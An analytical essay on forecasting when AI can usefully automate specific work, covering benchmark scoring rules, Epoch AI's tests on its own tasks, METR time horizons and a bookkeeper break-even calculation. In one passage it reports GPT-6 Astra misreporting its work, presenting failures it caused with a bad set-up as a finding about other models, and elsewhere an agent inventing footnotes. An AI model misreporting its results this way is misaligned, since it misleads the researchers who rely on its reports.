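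The same model scores much lower if it gets credit only when it meets every requirement of a task. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model has a 90% chance of meeting each one, independently of the others. It meets 18 on average, and an expert might well prefer its work to that of a professional in a hurry, but it meets all 20 only 12% of the time. At 99% per requirement, it would meet all of them 82% of the time. A model can therefore improve a lot while its score under such a rule stays near zero, and the score may then rise very quickly.

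The right comparison for a model's 12% is a person's score on the same tasks under the same rule. That score may be well below 100%, because professionals also miss requirements.

Another strict rule requires a model to succeed at the same task several times in a row. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts in an Artificial Analysis test about spreadsheets and reports. Its average success rate on a single attempt could be anywhere from 62.5% to about 91%. The rate is 62.5% if the model always gets some questions right and always gets the rest wrong. It is about 91% if the model is equally likely to fail on any question, because 0.91^5 is about 0.625.

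An employer could find out which questions the first model fails and give those to a person, but she would have to check every answer from the second.

None of these rules measures the usefulness threshold. RLI comes closest, since it also reports how much money an agent would save. But if an agent fails a project, RLI treats the agent's cost as infinite and the saving as zero. A client might fix a nearly finished floor plan in two hours and still save money. RLI therefore leaves out cases where AI is useful but not yet good enough to work alone.

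The scores also differ because the teams chose different tasks. SemiAnalysis picked fields where it expects advanced AI to be valuable first, and deliberately left out government, real estate and insurance. RLI covers 23 of Upwork's 64 work categories and excludes physical labour. The scores of 41.3% and 12% are averages over the tasks each team chose, so neither is the chance that AI can do a task outside that selection.

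Sometimes a model scores low on tasks it is able to do. SemiAnalysis reports that safety filters, which block some requests about dangerous subjects, lowered the results of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on GDPx. Without the three affected fields (security, biology and alignment), Astra would have come first. A customer who needs help with materials science would care more about that ranking than about the published one.

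### Testing AI on one's own tasks

GDPval involved hundreds of experts and probably cost millions of dollars, yet a firm still can't use it to find out about its own invoices. Epoch AI's essay proposes a cheaper method that anyone can use on their own work. It gives up some rigour and speed for a much closer match to the task in question:

1. Choose tasks that staff really do, with a result that somebody uses.
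2. Give the AI the material a member of staff would have, and ask for finished work.
3. Judge the result by the standard for staff. The question is whether they would use it.
4. Record what went wrong and why.
5. Forecast when the output will be good enough to use, and repeat the test as models improve.

Anson Ho, the researcher who wrote the essay, picked three tasks he expected to be difficult for AI. He spent 30 to 60 minutes trying to get AI to do each one, and it failed at all of them. Each task needed a different kind of argument for the date he gave.

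The website task was to rebuild the interface of GATE, Epoch's economic model of automation, which has more than forty adjustable settings. Ho gave Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, the academic paper behind GATE, the original website and a description of the graphs he wanted. He guessed that a person who knew the paper would need several days. Based on METR's time horizons, he expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a person about one day, so success by then seemed possible but unlikely.

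He also considered how the attempt would probably fail. GATE's calculations are numerically unstable, so a programmer would have to check many graphs and adjust the code repeatedly to get them right. Other bugs might appear only after many people had tried different settings. Because of these problems, his estimate for the end of 2026 was 10%, and he allowed about another year for fixing them.

Ho found no trend to project for the task of writing an article. Progress could still be fast, because AI writing had already improved a lot and many of Claude's problems were with graphs and data analysis, which he expected to improve along with coding. Claude also had too little information about his preferences, which seemed fixable. But good writing is hard to measure, and so hard for a lab to train for, which could slow progress. Labs also have more to gain from coding. By Ho's figures, the US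 has about 1.7 million software jobs with median pay of $133,000, and about 350,000 writing jobs at around $70,000. Multiplying jobs by median pay gives about $226 billion for software and $25 billion for writing, a ninefold difference.

Ho found the case for slow progress stronger, so he gave this task the latest of his three dates. His argument is reasonable, but it depends heavily on how much skill carries over from the work labs focus on. If better coding also fixes the graphs and data analysis, as Ho expected, labs might need to do little work on writing specifically.

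The third task was to move a finished article from Google Docs to two websites. Claude couldn't copy the whole text, so it scrolled through the document one screenshot at a time. ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, copied the main text but made up the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have published the article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

METR had found that time horizons were much shorter for this kind of visual computer use than for software but were growing at a similar rate, and labs had a strong incentive to make models better at it. Ho therefore put even odds as early as mid-2028 despite these failures. Average quality isn't all that matters, as the cursor over the publish button shows. An employer may refuse to use an agent that usually does the job well if its rare mistakes are public and hard to undo.

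A list of specific failures helps a forecaster more than just knowing that AI failed, because some failures are easier to forecast than others. Copying text between windows is a narrow skill that many companies are trying to improve. When an article reads slightly wrong throughout, the problem has no single cause, so it is much harder to predict when anyone will fix it.

Ho didn't expect to lose his job even when AI can do all three tasks. For example, if Claude gets better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, the staff will still need to ask good follow-up questions during the conversation. He expected people to underestimate the number of such bottlenecks, because they often notice one only after AI has removed the previous one.

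### Why 65% of a rubric is still a failed task

In October 2026 Epoch expanded Ho's experiment into a larger project, the Epoch Automation Reports. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested six leading models on five categories of work, including graphic design and planning research projects. They graded the results with a rubric based on what Epoch expects from its staff. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra came first, each meeting 65% of the rubric items on average.

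If a staff member had submitted any of these pieces of work, Epoch would have rejected it or sent it back for revision. By the standard of finished work, the success rate was therefore zero, not 65%.

An average over rubric items can give very different models the same score. Suppose a test has ten tasks with 20 items each. One model meets 13 items on every task, so it completes no task. Another meets all 20 items on six tasks and only 10 of the 80 items on the remaining four. Both meet 130 of the 200 items, or 65%, but a firm could hand six tasks to the second model and none to the first. The models Epoch tested were closer to the first.

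Models may meet the easy items on a rubric first, so a score of 65% doesn't mean that a model is 65% of the way to automating the work. Hong and colleagues found that models could suggest promising research directions but had trouble turning them into experiments that somebody could run. In one pilot experiment, Astra set too low a limit on how much text the tested models could produce, and 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models' abilities, which would have left a researcher who trusted it worse off than with no experiment.

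The remaining 35% could therefore take much longer than the first 65%. It could also come quickly if one improvement, such as checking the set-up before interpreting the results, fixes many items at once. The score alone isn't enough to tell which is more likely.

Rubric scores are also only loosely connected to usefulness. Hong and colleagues say it would be fine to automate a task once AI scores 100%, but AI can become useful before then if its mistakes are quick to fix. When they asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Fable 5.1 included far too much information, while a designer at Epoch produced a simple chart. The designer would see at once what to cut from Fable's version. The flawed experiment is a worse starting point, even if it meets more of its rubric, because finding the error takes an expert who suspects one. To predict when AI will become useful, forecasters need to know how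 long people spend checking and correcting its output, which a rubric score doesn't measure.

Epoch removed one task, making a basic chart, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart at the first attempt. Epoch's staff now partly automate this step in their daily work. This is a small but unusually clear example of a model becoming useful for a named task, because the same organisation ran the test and adopted the automation.

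Dropping charts also lowered the average score, which would have been about 71% rather than 65% if Epoch had kept them as a sixth category with full marks. If a test drops each task once AI can do it, its average may stay flat for years while staff hand AI one task after another. Epoch would help forecasters more by publishing the date each task leaves the list.

Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models. None met the standard for staff, including Fable 5.2, which reportedly scored 41.3% on RLI. The two results are compatible, since RLI measures the share of projects that a client would accept, while Hong's test covered a few kinds of work at a single organisation. But they do show that a model's score on somebody else's tasks is a poor guide to how well it will do one's own.

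### How much a small test can show

The main advantage of Epoch's method is that it tests AI on people's real work, so nobody has to guess whether the test resembles those people's jobs. Its disadvantages are small samples, subjective grading and weak elicitation, which matter more for some purposes than others.

Three tasks are far too few to estimate how much of a job AI can do. A model that could complete half of all such tasks would still fail all three one time in eight. Larger tests have the same problem to a lesser degree. Fable 5 completed 35 of the 218 RLI projects it was tested on, or 16.1%. Evaluators couldn't finish the remaining projects because the US government restricted access to the model. With the usual margin of error, its true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 22%. That is still clearly above the 2.5% from October 2025, so the rise on RLI isn't due to chance.

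For a forecast about one task, the number of attempts at that task matters more than the number of different tasks. The bookkeeper's employer could have AI reconcile the invoices for each of the last 12 months. If the bookkeeper accepted all 12 reconciliations, that would be encouraging, but a system that fails one month in ten would have a 28% chance of getting all 12 right. The employer would need 29 successes in a row to bring that chance below 5%. She may need less certainty if the bookkeeper will check the results anyway.

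Subjective grading is harder to fix with more data. Ho decided for himself whether an article was good enough, knew that Claude had written it, and has strong preferences about style. Another editor might have published it. But the person who has to use the work is often the right judge of whether it is usable, and an employer decides whether to buy the software by her own standard. The bigger danger is that the standard changes between tests. People may get used to AI's mistakes and stop noticing them, or become stricter as better models come out. Employers can reduce this problem by writing the rubric before the first test and mixing in some unlabeled human work, as GDPval does.

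Epoch AI has also tried rating tasks instead of testing them. It published a list of more than sixty tasks involved in AI research and rated each from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The list covers far more work than anyone could test in an afternoon, and repeating the ratings would show how the share of automated tasks changes. But a rating's accuracy depends on the rater's experience with the task, and ratings don't leave a record of failures that others can check.

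AI looks less capable than it is when the tester puts little effort into getting good results from it. Ho could have improved his results by spending longer on each task, and he pointed out that some programmers get much more out of the same tools than he does. He kept the effort low on purpose, to match how he uses AI at work. This is a serious flaw in a test of whether any AI system can do a task, and the generous set-up the RLI team used in July is a better guide to that. But a test by a busy person with an hour to spare may be a better guide to when ordinary bookkeepers will find AI worth using.

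The best approach is probably to run the test twice, once with a set-up that staff would manage themselves and once with help from someone who is very good with AI tools. A much better result with the expert's help would suggest that better products or training could make AI useful for the task before a better model does. If even the expert's set-up fails, the firm is more likely to need a better model.

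## Can past progress be projected to a date for one task?

If AI fails on the bookkeeper's invoices even with an expert's set-up, her employer will want to know how long to wait for a model that succeeds. One way to estimate this is to take a measure of AI ability that has grown steadily and extend its trend until it reaches the level the task requires. METR's time horizon is a popular choice because it is measured in hours of human work, and people can estimate how many hours almost any task takes. Deciding which horizon applies to invoices is much harder than the arithmetic, and the choice can move the projected date by years.

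### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method:

1. METR collects over a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each comes with full instructions and a result that a computer can grade.
2. Skilled professionals do most of the tasks as fast as they can, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. For the other tasks it relies on estimates.
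3. An AI agent attempts each task six times.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task.
5. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the length at which it crosses 80%.

The curve is logistic, which means S-shaped:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × log2(h / t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon (the task length at which the chance of success is 50%) and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the average β on its software tasks at roughly 0.6. At that value, doubling a task's length divides the odds of success by about 1.8, and the 80% horizon is about a fifth of the 50% horizon.

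A 2-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person 2 hours, and agents usually finish them several times faster. The 50% success rate at that length is an average across tasks, so an agent may reliably succeed at some and fail at others. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A projection can therefore estimate when a model will succeed at most tasks of a given length, but a model could succeed at any one of those tasks much earlier or later.

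### From a horizon to a date

The doubling time is how long the horizon takes to double. If it stays constant, the wait for a task is

months to wait = doubling time × log2(task length / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. A 2-hour horizon must double three times to reach a 16-hour task, which takes 12 months if each doubling takes 4 months.

In May 2026 METR measured an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. The bookkeeper's 4 hours of invoices are 1.29 times as long, so the horizon has to grow by 0.37 of a doubling. METR originally found that horizons had doubled every 7 months since 2019, and possibly every 4 months in 2024. The wait is about 1.5 months if horizons double every 4 months and about 2.6 months if they double every 7, so the model the employer needs should have arrived in June or July 2026.

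That assumes invoices are as easy for AI as software tasks of the same length. But a bookkeeper spends much of her time in accounting programs, and METR found that horizons for tasks done by looking at the screen and clicking were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. The table gives the wait from May 2026 for several sizes of this gap.

| 80% horizon for this kind of work | Wait if it doubles every 4 months | Wait if it doubles every 7 months |
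|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours (no gap) | 1.5 months | 2.6 months |
| 4.7 minutes (40 times shorter) | 23 months | 40 months |
| 3.7 minutes (50 times shorter) | 24 months | 42 months |
| 1.9 minutes (100 times shorter) | 28 months | 49 months |

With a gap of 50, the dates move to May 2028 and November 2029. Switching from the fast doubling time to the slow one multiplies the wait by 1.75, while switching from software to computer use multiplies it by 16. For this task, the choice between software and computer use therefore affects the forecast more than whether AI progress is speeding up.

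### How good is the estimate of the gap?

Dividing METR's time horizons by 40 to 100 has become a standard adjustment. In a February 2026 essay for Epoch AI about his own job, Ho used it to reduce a five-hour horizon to three minutes. But the figure comes from an analysis METR published in July 2025, and the best models it covered date from March 2025, when the gap was about 50-fold.

For this, METR used public scores from two benchmarks, OSWorld and WebArena, instead of running new experiments, and estimated how long the benchmarks' tasks take people. It had only overall scores for OSWorld, so it had to assume that success falls with task length as steeply as it does on software tasks. METR describes its uncertainty about the result as high. Applying the gap to the 80% horizon, as in the table, relies on the same assumption.

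OSWorld's tasks are also much shorter than the bookkeeper's month of invoices. They include adding page numbers to a document and exporting a spreadsheet. Epoch AI puts the median time people need at about 112 seconds, and the bookkeeper's task takes nearly 130 times as long. The benchmark also keeps changing. Epoch AI found that an update in July 2025 affected most of the task instructions, so older and newer scores are hard to compare.

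The gap between the software and computer-use horizons could have changed a lot since March 2025, even if METR was right at the time. METR found similar growth rates in both kinds of work, but a small difference compounds. Suppose the software horizon doubled every 4 months over the 14 months to May 2026. If the computer-use horizon doubled every 3 months, the gap would have fallen from a factor of 50 to about 22. If it doubled every 6 months, the gap would have grown to about 112.

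Some of the gap may also be easy to close. OSWorld found that 75% of the failures it examined involved inaccurate mouse clicks. An employer could avoid this problem if her accounting program lets an agent read and write records directly. Handling the same invoices might then be closer to a software task. But METR warns that clicking may not explain the poor results on WebArena, where agents could read the text of the web page instead of a picture of it.

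Growth rates also differ between some fields. METR estimated that the distance Tesla's self-driving system covers between failures doubled only about every 20 months. At that rate, closing a 50-fold gap and reaching a 4-hour task would take ten years. In other fields, length predicts difficulty poorly. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a Google model, answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of half an hour or more. METR recommends reporting a plain success rate in such cases.

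### How long is the task, really?

The 4 hours in the formula may be too low, because the bookkeeper already knows which suppliers send duplicate invoices and who to call in the warehouse. METR times people who have little background, such as a new hire or a freelancer. If a competent newcomer would need 8 hours, the forecast should compare 8 hours with METR's horizon, which adds one doubling, or 4 to 7 months.

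It might also be much shorter. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because people could easily split up the work. If the bookkeeper's 200 invoices are separate problems, she spends an average of 72 seconds on each, which is within even the 3.7-minute horizon in the table.

Task length would then no longer be the obstacle, but a model that gets 80% of invoices right would still make 40 errors a month. The employer should forecast the error rate per invoice instead. Real invoices are probably a mix, since most can be matched to an order at a glance but a few depend on what happened with the same supplier three months earlier.

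### Reliability and judgement

METR's most quoted figures are for 50% success, which is far too low for accounts. Its curve also gives estimates of the wait for higher success rates, assuming β is 0.6 and the curve keeps its shape. For a 4-hour software task and a 4-month doubling time, the wait, counted from May 2026, is 1.5 months for 80% success, 7 months for 90% and 23 months for 99%. With a 7-month doubling time, the wait for 99% is 40 months. Requiring 99% success delays the date about as much as moving from software to computer use.

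The 99% figures deserve little weight. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend because the 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends.

The curve may also be a poor guide to high reliability on other kinds of work. *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, an essay from the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, discusses large programming jobs that an agent can easily check for itself. Its author expected the 50% horizon for such jobs to reach years or decades by the end of 2026, but the 90% horizon to be only hours or days. METR's usual curve would imply a much smaller gap, with the 50% horizon about 13 times the 90% horizon.

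The essay also argues that results on METR's tasks understate what AI can do when work is easy to check. An agent can write tests, run them and fix whatever fails, so a bad early decision rarely ruins the result. Compared with METR's tasks, the author estimated that 50% horizons were around 20 times longer on these easily checked tasks and two or three times shorter on randomly selected tasks inside AI companies.

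Reconciling invoices is partly like this. An agent can check whether the totals match, but matching totals don't show whether the agent should have accepted a late delivery charge.

When METR graded agents' work as a person would, rather than with automatic tests, performance dropped substantially. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), which METR published in November 2026, presents a larger set of tasks, including open-ended ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models designed new AI tests, and that the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These tasks are much vaguer than bookkeeping, but the results show that a long time horizon on well-specified work doesn't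 automatically carry over to other work.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than forecasts based on METR's results, and that the difference is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than an extension of METR's chart would predict. Redwood's author, writing in the spring, didn't think the gap for work inside AI companies was growing quickly. If Naam is right, a fixed adjustment for domain isn't enough, because the doubling time for real work is longer too.

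METR also warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on the task set it used in May. When a model passes nearly every task in a test, it is hard to tell from the results where it would start to fail. The warning hardly affects a 4-hour task at 80% success, but it matters a good deal for projecting from a 50% horizon, because an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours implies a 50% horizon of about 15 hours, close to that limit.

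### Will the doubling time hold?

Part of the variation in published doubling times comes from the tests. When METR changed its tasks and software in January 2026, its estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, because estimates for older models went down and those for recent ones went up (METR, 2026). GPT-5's estimated horizon rose by 55% though the model had not changed, a difference equal to about two and a half months of progress at a 4-month doubling time.

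Progress could slow. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the January results, puts recent growth at about tenfold a year, compared with threefold before 2024. It attributes the faster pace to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward for success. Labs could increase spending on this very quickly while it was a small part of their budgets, but spending can't keep rising as fast once it takes up a sizable share of their computing power. The post therefore predicts that growth will return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027.

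The slowdown hadn't shown up in METR's tests by November. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report in The Information that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that GPT-6 Astra could complete tasks that take a person about a working week. These figures are second-hand, and Faisal doesn't give the success rate.

METR also spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because Anthropic's staff were using AI in their research. METR gave a range of 1.3 to 3 times for the speedup. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify much of this.

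Doubling the pace would halve every figure in the table, turning 24 months into 12. But the index behind the estimate covers tasks that are easy to verify. If progress is speeding up only on those tasks, the gap between them and office work will widen, and the employer will benefit very little.

### Fitting a curve to success rates

A forecaster can also follow the success rate on a fixed set of tasks and project when it will be high enough. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research group MIT FutureTech, applied this method to far more varied work than METR's. The researchers took more than 6,000 tasks from O*NET that involve text, had GPT-5 write realistic examples, and collected answers from 41 models released between June 2023 and August 2025. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers without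 knowing that AI had written them. An answer passed if a manager would accept it without edits.

Across all models, 60% of answers passed. Leading models' success rate on tasks that take a person about 1.5 hours rose from 60% in the second quarter of 2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025. Mertens and colleagues estimate that if the trend continues, success rates on most of these tasks will be between 88% and 97% by 2030.

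The projection assumes that the odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, grow by the same factor each year. When the success rate rose from 60% to 70% over 15 months, the odds rose from 1.5 to 2.33, an increase of 56%. At that pace, the success rate on a 1.5-hour task would reach 80% in early 2027, 90% in mid-2029 and 99% in about 2036. The later gains take longer because the success rate follows an S-curve, rising fastest in the middle and slowing as it approaches 100%.

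The study also shows how misleading a doubling time can be. Success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. In office and administrative support, the models' average success rate was 64%, and making a task ten times longer lowered it by only about 3 percentage points. When length has so little effect, a small improvement in success rates greatly increases the task length at which models reach a given rate. The length at which leading models reached 60% doubled every 2.7 months, or grew about 47-fold over the same 15 months in which success on 1.5-hour tasks rose by ten percentage points. For this reason, Mertens and colleagues prefer to measure progress by success rates. METR would probably agree, because it considers horizons meaningless when the slope β is below 0.25, and the slope in this study is equivalent to about 0.08.

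They describe two ways automation could arrive. If AI's success rate falls steeply as tasks get longer, as in METR's data, a better model can go from nearly always failing at a task to nearly always succeeding within a short time, like a wave crashing. If the rate falls gently, AI improves gradually at everything, like a rising tide. The bookkeeper would have several years' notice if the improvement were gradual, but much less if it were sudden.

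It isn't clear why the two sets of results differ so much. Mertens and colleagues removed the shortest tasks from METR's data and still found a steep slope. They also calculated that errors in people's time estimates would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference. They think a more likely explanation is that METR's technical tasks have one right answer and require every step to work, while most office tasks leave more room for error.

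The study's format is another possible reason. Every task fit into a prompt of about 150 words, with all the necessary information, and models had to answer in at most 700 words. A marketing plan that would take a week becomes a page of text, and a grader may accept it without noticing what a week of research would have changed. The bookkeeper's 200 invoices wouldn't fit in the prompt. The 64% is more relevant to questions she might ask a model, such as how to handle one disputed invoice, than to the whole month's work. Mertens and colleagues call their 2030 projection an upper bound, since growth in computing power may slow.

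An employer with her own test results can fit the same kind of curve to her task. Say an agent produces acceptable reconciliations for 2 of 12 past months today and 4 of 12 six months later. Its odds of success have risen from 0.2 to 0.5, and at that rate it will reach 80% success about 14 months after the second test. If the bookkeeper had rejected one more reconciliation in the second test, the wait would be 29 months. The curve is a good guide only if she has many test cases or several rounds of testing, and the agent succeeds often enough to show a trend. It is then better than METR's formula, because she doesn't have to guess which domain the task belongs to.

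### Success rates in everyday use

Records of how people use AI offer a check on both slopes. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, Massenkoff and colleagues, 2026) analysed a million conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat website, and a million records from its API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Both sets of data come from November 2025, when most people were using Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude judged whether each task had succeeded and how long a person would have taken, so its errors affect the results.

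On the API, success fell from around 60% for tasks of under an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of 5 hours or more. The fitted line crosses 50% at 3.5 hours, compared with the 2 hours METR measured for the same model. On Claude.ai, success fell much more slowly, and extending the line puts the 50% point at about 19 hours.

Much of the difference probably arises because people using chat can break a long task into steps and correct Claude as they go, while the API records contain only single exchanges. If the bookkeeper pastes in ten invoices at a time and points out each mistake, Claude can process a month's invoices even if it would fail when given all 200 at once. But this takes her a good part of the 4 hours, so the 19-hour horizon doesn't show that AI has reached the usefulness threshold for 19-hour tasks.

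Users' choice of tasks affects both figures. METR gives every model the same tasks, but people tend not to bring Claude tasks they expect it to fail. Businesses on the API choose tasks that suit automation, and people in chat choose tasks that benefit from discussion. If people try long tasks only when they have a good reason to think Claude can do them, success may also fall less as tasks get longer than it would on a fixed set of tasks. With METR's average slope, making a task five times longer would cut success from 60% to about 27%. The fall to 45% on the API is much closer to what Mertens and colleagues found, but users' choices may explain part of that agreement.

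These choices also make usage data a poor basis for projecting dates. Anthropic (2026) published another report in March, on usage in February, after it had released better models. Success rates could stay the same between two such reports even if AI had improved a great deal, because people bring harder tasks to better models. The data are more useful for finding out what AI can already do with ordinary users, and how much a person's help adds.

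### Tasks with no trend to extend

None of these curves gives a date for a task that AI has always failed. Three failures in three tests are compatible with a first success next year or in twenty years.

Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that extending trends works well for tasks AI can already do to some extent and badly for the rest. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do included none of the abilities that seemed important by 2025, such as programming, mathematics and answering questions about a text. The economists Frey and Osborne made a similar mistake in 2013 when they assumed that computers would do best at tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules. Within a decade, language models were doing many tasks for which nobody had written such rules.

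For tasks AI can't yet do, Erdil proposes starting from the human brain, which shows how much computing power and experience is enough. He thinks AI developers already have as much computing power as a brain uses, and enough data for most tasks, but lack a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. Finding one could take anywhere from about 10^30 operations, the most that researchers may have used so far, to about 10^45, his upper limit for what evolution used. If each power of ten is equally likely, a thousandfold increase in computing by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 powers and gives a 20% chance of success. He halves this to 10% because the model may be wrong, then says the real figure should be significantly higher, since developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing power.

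It is hard to put much trust in that number, because the same calculation gives 60% with an upper limit of 10^35 instead of 10^45. It is also a forecast of human-level AI in general, not of any one task. For a single task, Erdil's idea about the order in which AI will master tasks is more useful. He expects AI to catch up first where it has more data than people do and where evolution hasn't given people an especially good algorithm. Evolution had a very long time to improve how people see and move, but none to improve their bookkeeping, so AI should be able to process invoices well before it can load a dishwasher. One reason for caution is that most firms keep their accounts private, which leaves labs with less data to train on.

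Structured expert judgement is the remaining option. Several people who know the task or the technology give separate estimates, compare their reasons and then revise their estimates. This method can be used for any task, including those with no trend, such as the article for which Ho had to rely on his own judgement. It is also the best way to choose between several possible trends. However, experts can share a mistake, and a median that looks precise will hide it.

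The formula helps by breaking one hard question into smaller ones. A bookkeeper can estimate how long a competent stranger would need and how many errors the firm can tolerate. An AI researcher can estimate the horizon for that kind of work and how fast it is growing. Suppose three experts disagree only about the horizon. One thinks it is the same as for software, another thinks it is 10 times shorter, and the third thinks it is 50 times shorter. With a 4-month doubling time, they would forecast waits of 1.5, 15 and 24 months from May 2026.

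Averaging those answers would hide a disagreement that the employer can investigate in an afternoon. She could have one agent use the accounting program on screen and give another direct access to the same records. If only the agent with direct access succeeds, the firm may need a different connection to its accounts more than a better model.

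## When is a capable model worth paying for?

For the bookkeeper's employer, AI becomes useful when its total cost is less than the 160 dollars a month she pays now. That total includes the AI itself, someone to check its work, the months the bookkeeper has to do again and the mistakes nobody catches. The employer can't tell when to start using AI just from the date it will reach 80% success, because that date doesn't account for what the failures will cost her.

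### The break-even condition

Written out, AI is cheaper when

run cost + review cost + (share of outputs rejected × human cost) + (share of outputs with a missed error × loss per error) < human cost

The run cost is the fee for having AI reconcile one month of invoices, and the review cost is the bookkeeper's pay for the time she spends checking the result. If she rejects it, she does the whole month herself. A missed error is one she doesn't notice, such as a duplicate invoice that the firm then pays.

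Suppose the AI costs 8 dollars a month to run, the bookkeeper spends 45 minutes (30 dollars) checking its work, and she rejects 35% of the reconciliations and does them by hand for 160 dollars each. The average monthly cost is 8 + 30 + 0.35 × 160 = 94 dollars, which is 66 dollars less than doing every reconciliation by hand. If she catches every serious error, using the AI is cheaper as long as she rejects no more than 76% of the reconciliations.

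She probably won't catch every error. If she misses one in 5% of months, and each missed error costs the firm 2,000 dollars on average, that adds 100 dollars a month. The total rises to 194 dollars, so AI isn't worth using. AI would break even if she missed an error in 66 / 2,000, or 3.3%, of months. At a 5% rate, AI is worth using only if she rejects less than about 14% of months, instead of 76%.

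A fair comparison also counts the bookkeeper's mistakes. If she misses a 2,000-dollar error in 2% of the months she does herself, those errors add an average of 40 dollars a month, which brings the cost of her work to 200 dollars. The months she redoes after rejecting the AI's version also cost 200 dollars. The break-even rate for AI then rises from 3.3% to 4.6%. Employers who have never audited their bookkeeper's work may therefore hold AI to a stricter standard than they intend.

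The condition also assumes that the bookkeeper redoes a month's work from scratch whenever she rejects it. If she can usually fix it in an hour, rejected work costs 14 dollars a month on average instead of 56.

### Why checking can matter more than quality

The table starts from the 194-dollar case and halves one number at a time.

| Change | Average monthly cost |
|---|---|
| None | $194 |
| AI costs half as much to run | $190 |
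| Checking takes half as long | $179 |
| The bookkeeper rejects half as many months | $166 |
| Half as many months contain a missed error | $144 |

Only the last change brings the cost below 160 dollars. A better model doesn't always reduce the number of missed errors. In the 194-dollar case, 40 months in 100 contain a serious error, and the bookkeeper catches 35 of them. Suppose a new model makes serious errors in only 20 months, but they are harder to spot and she catches 15, so she still misses five. The average cost is 162 dollars, so AI still isn't worth using, even though its error rate has halved. If she had caught the same proportion of errors as before, the cost would have been 116 dollars.

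Errors may well become harder to spot, as the oversights of the stronger models on AA-Briefcase suggest. *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability* (Somerstep, Guha and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Kimi-k2.5, a Chinese model tested on almost 5,000 simulated work scenarios from nine occupations. The agent scored 4.08 out of 5 on average for following the intended steps, but got only about 60% of its tool calls right. A tool call is an instruction to another program, such as one to record a payment. A bookkeeper who checks only that the agent followed the right steps could easily miss a payment the agent entered for the wrong supplier.

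These results come from an artificial test in which AI wrote the scenarios, simulated the other programs and graded the work, but they still suggest that a reviewer should check individual entries. Somerstep and colleagues also found that help from a simulated user made agents better at completing the steps but worse at getting the tool calls right.

More checking often saves money. In the 194-dollar case, a second review that costs another 30 dollars and catches four out of five of the remaining errors lowers the total to about 150 dollars, even though the bookkeeper then has to redo 39% of the months instead of 35%. Further checks are worth adding as long as each extra dollar spent on them prevents more than a dollar of losses. But if a thorough check takes almost as long as doing the invoices by hand, there is little to gain from using AI.

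The cost of an error depends more on the firm than on the model. A second firm might have a supplier who promptly refunds any double payment, so a missed error costs it only 200 dollars. Its average monthly cost is then 104 dollars, and it should start using AI today. The first firm may have to wait years, even though it has the same software and invoices. A forecast of when AI becomes useful for a task should therefore specify what a mistake costs, or give the share of firms for which AI will be worth using by a certain date.

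### Do people know when AI saves them time?

In 2025, METR tested whether AI saves experienced programmers time. Sixteen programmers worked on 246 tasks from open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards the programmers still believed it had cut the time by 20%.

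The programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent time reading and correcting the code. Their hourly pay mattered far more than the price of the AI, so even free AI would not have reached the usefulness threshold for these tasks. The result is weak evidence about beginners or programmers working on unfamiliar code.

In February 2026, METR reported on a second trial with newer tools. Programmers from the first trial were about 18% faster with AI, and new recruits about 4% faster, though in both groups the margin of error included no effect. METR considered the figures unreliable because many programmers had left out tasks they didn't want to do without AI. If AI helps most with those tasks, the true speedup is larger.

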